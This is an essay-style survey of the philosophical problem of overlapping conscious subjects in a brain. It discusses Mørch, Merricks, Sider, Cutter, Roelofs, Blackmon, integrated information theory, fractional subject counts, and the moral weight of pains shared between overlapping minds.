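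Counting the two hemispheres as conscious would add only a subject or two, but counting parts that lack just one or two neurons would add far more. Suppose a brain has N neurons and its owner would stay conscious after losing any one of them. The brain then contains N parts that each lack one neuron, and any of them could apparently sustain a mind by itself. In a human brain, N is about 86 billion. There are also N(N − 1)/2 parts that lack two neurons, or about 3.7 × 10²¹.

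### Three claims that can't all be true

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of what surrounds it. Your height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room isn't, because you can lose that property when someone taller walks in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, like height. Pumping the oxygen out of a room makes people unconscious, but only because it changes their brains.

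Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, argues that almost any theory of consciousness has to give up one of three claims: that consciousness is intrinsic (it doesn't depend on a system's surroundings), that conscious systems don't overlap, and that consciousness consists in more basic properties, such as physical ones. If the first and third claims are true, the part of a brain that includes all but one of its neurons must be conscious whenever an exact physical copy of that part would be conscious alone. But that part overlaps the whole brain, which is also conscious, so the second claim would be false.

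| Claim given up | Is the whole brain conscious? | Are the N parts conscious? | The cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious systems don't overlap | Yes | Yes | Billions of subjects in one head |
| Consciousness is intrinsic | Yes | No | A part's consciousness depends on what it is attached to |
| Consciousness consists in more basic properties | Yes, or a non-physical subject is | No | Consciousness is something extra, and it is hard to see what it does |

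Other theories face the same choice as integrated information theory. If we take one neuron out of a global workspace, what remains is almost certainly still a global workspace. Supporters of global workspace theory could say that only the largest workspace is conscious, but whether a workspace is the largest depends on what other workspaces there are.

Mørch mentions two rules meant to prevent conscious systems from overlapping, and rejects both. A theory could require a workspace of some exact size, or it could say that only the smallest possible workspace is conscious. She objects that a child's consciousness grows with its brain, which neither rule allows. The rules may also fail to prevent overlap. If a mind needs exactly N − 1 neurons, a brain of N neurons contains N such minds. If any three units out of four are enough, there are four smallest sets, and any two of them share two units.

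### Houses, rocks and people

The philosopher Trenton Merricks raised the problem in 1998 for whole people. All of a person except one finger is a large part of that person, and somebody exactly like that part could walk about and be conscious. In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks still denies that the part is a second conscious being. He infers that the features and arrangement of a thing's smallest parts don't settle whether it is conscious. He argues that if many conscious beings shared his chair, some would survive a haircut and others wouldn't, and his marriage would be polygamous.

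Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, answers that the same reasoning would give us too many houses. All of a house except one window isn't itself a house, although an exact copy of that part, standing alone, would be. Sider calls a property maximal if large parts of a thing with that property don't have it themselves. He thinks being a house and being conscious are both maximal. Whether something is conscious therefore depends partly on what is attached to it, which is the conclusion Merricks finds unbelievable.

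The comparison works well for houses because nothing important depends on whether a house minus one window is also a house. Any disagreement would only be about the word. For minds, Sider uses "conscious\*" to mean the intrinsic part of being conscious. You and the part of you that excludes one finger are both conscious\*, but only you are conscious, because that part belongs to something larger that is conscious\*.

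In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter calls this reply a "wretched subterfuge", because if the part is intrinsically just like somebody in agony, its state is just as bad as agony, whatever we call it. This seems right. Either there is something it is like to be conscious\*, and the extra subjects exist after all, or there isn't, and Sider has to explain how a finger can make the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing.

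### Whether billions of minds would be absurd

Peter Unger raised a similar problem about clouds in 1980. A cloud minus one droplet also looks like a cloud, so the sky seems to contain far more clouds than anybody thought. He didn't think it would help to count only the largest one, because a cloud's edge is vague and many slightly different collections of droplets could be the largest. *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (Blackmon, 2021) reports that when Unger applied the problem to experience in 2004, he found it "very disturbing" that many individuals might be tasting his chocolate. He preferred to believe that the overlapping nervous systems in his head jointly cause one experience in a subject that isn't physical.

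Cutter turns the multiplication into an argument against physicalism. He begins with the claims that you are the only conscious being in your chair and that you are certainly not your brain minus one neuron. But if physicalism is true, that part of your brain is conscious too, because an exact copy of it would be conscious in a vat, with a computer supplying the missing signals. There would then be a second conscious being in your chair, so Cutter concludes that physicalism is false.

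He doesn't claim that dualism avoids the problem automatically. Some laws connecting brains with experiences would also produce billions of subjects, so dualists have to suppose that our world has a law that produces only one. A physicalist can object that this law does the same job as a rule that only the largest system counts. Cutter answers that in the dualist version the other systems really feel nothing, because no experience was added to them. That is an advantage over Sider's account, but it matters only if we already know there is just one subject.

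Roelofs (2024), in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds*, denies that we know this. They consider metaphysical, phenomenological and moral arguments for treating minds differently from other things, and conclude that many overlapping minds are no more of a problem than many overlapping objects. A theory that implies trillions of minds in one person may still be false, but we can't reject it just because it implies them.

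The phenomenological argument is that you find only one stream of experience when you introspect. This is the easiest argument to answer, because overlapping minds, like Edwards's conscious cells, needn't be aware of one another. Blackmon imagines many overlapping minds, each reporting that it is the only one there.

### A hemisphere and its copy

Integrated information theory avoids this crowd by letting only the most integrated of overlapping systems be conscious. Blackmon argues that this makes a system's consciousness depend on a mere comparison with other systems. He puts the case abstractly, but we can apply it to hemispheres. Suppose Ann's right hemisphere belongs to a more integrated whole, so on the theory it isn't a subject. Engineers build an exact copy of it, keep the copy in a tank and play it a recording of the signals that Ann's left hemisphere sends to the original, so every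 neuron in the copy fires in step with its twin. Nothing more integrated contains the copy, so on the theory the copy is conscious and the original isn't.

A philosophical zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious being but has no experience. Philosophers usually ask only whether we can conceive of one. According to Blackmon, the exclusion rule makes it likely that zombies exist, because some simple conscious systems probably have duplicates inside larger ones. He also points out that anyone who knew the theory to be true, and knew that she was conscious, could infer without looking that she was not part of anything more integrated than herself. This is less odd than it sounds, because someone who knows that she is awake and that people need oxygen can similarly infer something about the air.

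Mørch describes a much larger version of the gym, in which engineers connect brains in a grid and keep adding more at the far edge. Eventually, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid has more integrated information than any of its members, and they all lose consciousness, as the linked players did. Tononi told her that noise in the connections would stop the grid's integrated information from rising forever. She replies that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that even in practice a grid might have more integrated information than its parts if they were less integrated than brains.

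The theory's first axiom says that experience exists "intrinsically", which seems to contradict the exclusion rule. Supporters could reply with Mørch's reading, in which the word means that experience exists for itself, since something could exist for itself and still depend on its surroundings. This reading makes the theory consistent, but what the theory implies about the two hemispheres is still just as strange.

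Tononi has also appealed to simplicity, since one subject is fewer than billions. Blackmon replies that the theory posits fewer subjects but requires two kinds of physically identical thing, one conscious and one not. He adds that we don't get more cake by admitting that a cake has two halves. This is a fair reply for someone who thinks experience is nothing beyond the physical facts, because the parts' experiences would add nothing to the parts themselves. A dualist would have to count each experience as an additional thing that exists.

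Mørch suggests that the theory's best option may be to say that maximal integration only *causes* consciousness. A mug's warmth belongs to the mug even if a fire across the room produced it, and consciousness could likewise be intrinsic to a thing even if its surroundings help to produce it. Blackmon objects that Ann's hemisphere would still lack what its exact physical copy has. But he and Mørch mean different things by "intrinsic", since he requires physical duplicates to share every intrinsic property, which dualists don't have to accept. The comparison with the fire is weak, though, because heat travels from the fire to the mug, whereas in the grid nothing travels from the trillionth brain to most of the others.

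### People who notice that part of the brain has stopped

Blackmon also thinks there is evidence that parts of a conscious brain are conscious all along. Some of it comes from the Wada test, which puts one hemisphere to sleep at a time. One patient noticed no difference when his right hemisphere was asleep, but when his left was asleep, every word was on the tip of his tongue. Noticing that you have lost your words seems to require having had them. Since the awake hemisphere did the noticing, Blackmon infers that it was already conscious before the test, when it was part of a larger conscious brain. He makes the same argument about people who notice their abilities disappearing during a stroke.

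If the exclusion rule is true, he argues, the hemisphere either has false memories of being conscious or remembers what it was like to be a different subject. But the subject need not be a brain region. We can say that the patient's experience depended on two hemispheres before the injection and one afterwards, and that the same person correctly remembers having had language.

The report would also be the same on either view. The whole brain laid down the memories, and the hemisphere that stays awake keeps its share of them whether or not it was ever a separate subject. Blackmon says that his view is testable and that tests like this one have largely confirmed it, because patients might instead have seemed to wake up with no memories. But supporters of exclusion don't have to predict that outcome, so the test leaves open whether the hemisphere was already a subject an hour earlier.

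### Whether two subjects can share an experience

If the whole brain and a part of it are both subjects, they might share some experiences. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, gives the example of touch in your right hand. You and your left hemisphere might both feel it, although you have other experiences that the hemisphere lacks.

One argument against two subjects sharing an experience is that experiences affect one another. Coffee doesn't taste quite the same in Naples as in Edinburgh, so a taste shared by two subjects with different surroundings would have to taste two ways at once. Roelofs answers that the rest of your experience can affect how the coffee tastes even to a subject who has only the taste. That subject would taste the coffee as it tastes in Naples, without seeing the bay.

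Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, develops a stronger argument, which builds on work by Gregory Miller. Suppose you taste a cake, feel warm tea in your mouth and remember your childhood, all in one experience. Call these A, B and C. On one view of subjects, there is something further that has all three, and a second such thing could have A and B as well. Mørch finds no sign of these further things in experience and no need for them. On the view she prefers, a subject is just a set of experiences that meets two conditions:

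1. The experiences are unified with one another.
2. They are not unified with any other experience.

For A, B and C to be one subject, A and B must both be unified with C. But A and B can be a smaller subject within it only if they are not unified with C, so the smaller subject is impossible.

The argument depends entirely on the second condition. Roelofs drops it and allows any unified set to count as a subject in a minimal sense, including your visual experience without one tiny patch. Mørch admits that dismissing this as counterintuitive might beg the question. With the condition, her definition makes subjects maximal in Sider's sense, and we can ask again whether A and B together feel like something in the smaller set.

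The second condition also causes trouble if unity can be partial. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins joined at the head, and their brains are connected. According to Mørch, Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, and Krista through one of Tatiana's. Suppose one visual experience is unified with each twin's thoughts, but the twins' thoughts are not unified with each other. Then no set that includes this experience meets both conditions. If we leave out one twin's thoughts, the visual experience is unified with something outside the set, and if we include both twins' thoughts, the set isn't unified. The definition would imply that nobody has the experience. Mørch can say that the twins have two similar experiences from one eye, as two people do watching the same film.

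But if that reply works for the twins, it works for brains too. Perhaps a brain and the part of it that includes all but one neuron have two separate experiences that happen to be alike. Then they share no experience, and her two conditions are met twice. To rule out overlapping brains, the argument must also assume that systems sharing neurons must share experiences.

### Counts that aren't whole numbers

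The rival answers so far have all put the number of conscious subjects at a whole number, such as one, two or 86 billion. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, think it could also be 7/8, 1.34 or indeterminate. Like Mørch, they define a subject as a bundle of unified experiences that is not part of any larger such bundle. But they argue that if brain processes produce this unity, it can come in degrees.

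They imagine a workspace that supplies information to two clusters of processes, one with three members and one with four. Some information reaches all seven processes, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches one process in each. If all the information reached every process, there would be one subject. If the clusters never shared any, there might be two. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between these cases. They make the same point about an embryo that slowly becomes a newborn child. Unless it was conscious from the start or never becomes conscious, either consciousness appears in an instant or there is a stage between no subject and one subject.

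Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an intermediate count of subjects, such as exactly 0.36, from an indeterminate one, where there is no fact about whether the number is zero or one. They suspect that most vertebrates yield whole numbers only because of how their brains happen to be built, and that octopuses, conjoined twins or some AI systems might not. By contrast, the mathematics of integrated information theory always gives a whole number, so a tiny difference in structure can greatly change how many subjects there are.

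Many people will say they can't imagine being 1.34 subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that these people are trying to imagine one definite thing it is like to be something that isn't definitely one subject. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that such cases exist. A gradual cause can have an all-or-nothing effect, as when the heating switches on in a slowly cooling room. Schwitzgebel and Nelson would respond that the switch itself has intermediate states if you look closely, and that anyone who thinks consciousness has none needs an argument.

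Vagueness also offers a less drastic way to treat the N parts. A mountain has no exact edge, so its boundary can be drawn in countless ways, but we don't conclude that there are countless mountains. Perhaps a head contains one subject, and there is no fact about whether a certain neuron belongs to it. The N parts would then be N ways of drawing that subject's boundary. Cutter would object that, if physicalism is true, each of these candidates has whatever it takes to suffer. The suggestion also doesn't help with hemispheres, which are too different from the whole brain to count as versions of it.

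### One pain and two sufferers

The number of subjects in a brain would matter a great deal if whom to help depended on it. Jonathan Simon has argued that if overlapping minds exist, people with more neurons contain more of them and have higher moral status. Suppose two patients are in equal pain, one with 80 billion neurons and the other with 90 billion, but there is only one dose of painkiller. The larger brain has 12.5 per cent more parts that consist of the whole brain minus one neuron, about 3.2 times as many that leave out ten neurons, and about 130,000 times as many that leave out a hundred. If all of these parts suffer, the patient with the larger brain should get the dose, and the other patient's claim hardly counts.

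Cutter thinks this is absurd and takes that as a reason to believe that each person is one subject. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo suggested a different answer in 2024. According to Mørch, they argue that perhaps only the number of experiences matters, and that overlap gives one experience several subjects without adding experiences.

If Ann shares a headache with the part of her that includes everything except one neuron, that headache counts once. But if her two hemispheres each have a separate headache, they count as two, even if they feel exactly alike. On this way of counting, both patients have one pain and an equal claim to the dose.

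One of Cutter's two objections is that if A is in agony, it would surely be worse to make B feel that very same agony too. But this is convincing mainly when we picture B as a separate person who would otherwise be comfortable. Ann's brain and the part of it that includes all but one neuron are not separate in this way, because nobody could prevent the headache in the whole brain and leave it in the part.

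His other objection is harder to answer. If a pain is a complicated event in the brain, then that event minus the movement of one particle is presumably a pain too, so pains multiply just as subjects do. We might reply that nearly identical events count as one, as a concert minus a single note isn't a second concert. But then we can say the same about sufferers, which gives the two patients equal claims even if we count subjects. Whether we count pains or subjects still matters for parts such as hemispheres, which aren't near copies of the whole.

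### The players keep their minds

The players in the Chinese gym were conscious before they came in, and there is no reason to think that handing out tokens changes this, since they can still tell us when they are in pain. The gym therefore tests whether a whole can become conscious when its parts already are, but not whether a part can stop being conscious by joining a conscious whole, because we don't know that the gym is conscious.

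*Functionalism and the Number of Minds* (Pruss, 2004) describes a closer case. Like the tiny organism that did the work of one neuron, a conscious little man takes over the job of a small component of your brain. The job bores him, and he spends his spare time exploring. Pruss argues that a functionalist has to count both of you as conscious, so one mind can contain another without either being destroyed.

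If we accept functionalism, this is a good argument against a general ban on nesting, but we can't simply apply it to hemispheres. The little man and the player each have a complete brain, and most of what happens in it has nothing to do with the larger mind. But nearly everything a hemisphere does is part of the work of the whole brain, so it has no separate activity that would show us it was still conscious.

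The problem of the N parts also arises for the gym. If the gym is conscious and would remain so without any one of its players, then the gym minus that player might be conscious too. A hall of N players could then contain the players' minds, the gym's mind and N minds almost identical to the gym's. A functionalist could treat the near copies as one mind with a vague boundary and still count each player separately, because a player's experiences are nothing like the gym's.

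Pruss imagines two gyms in different cities that have identical lists and receive identical questions, so that each player always does the same as her double. He treats each player and her double as one unit, which counts as broken if they ever differ. These units are organised exactly as the players in either gym are. If functionalism implies that each gym is conscious, it seems to imply that the pair of gyms is a third conscious being, which Pruss considers absurd. A functionalist can reply that a mind needs parts that act on one another, and that the players in one city never affect those in the other. Pruss responds by linking the two gyms' inputs and outputs, but the players inside would still have no effect on their doubles.
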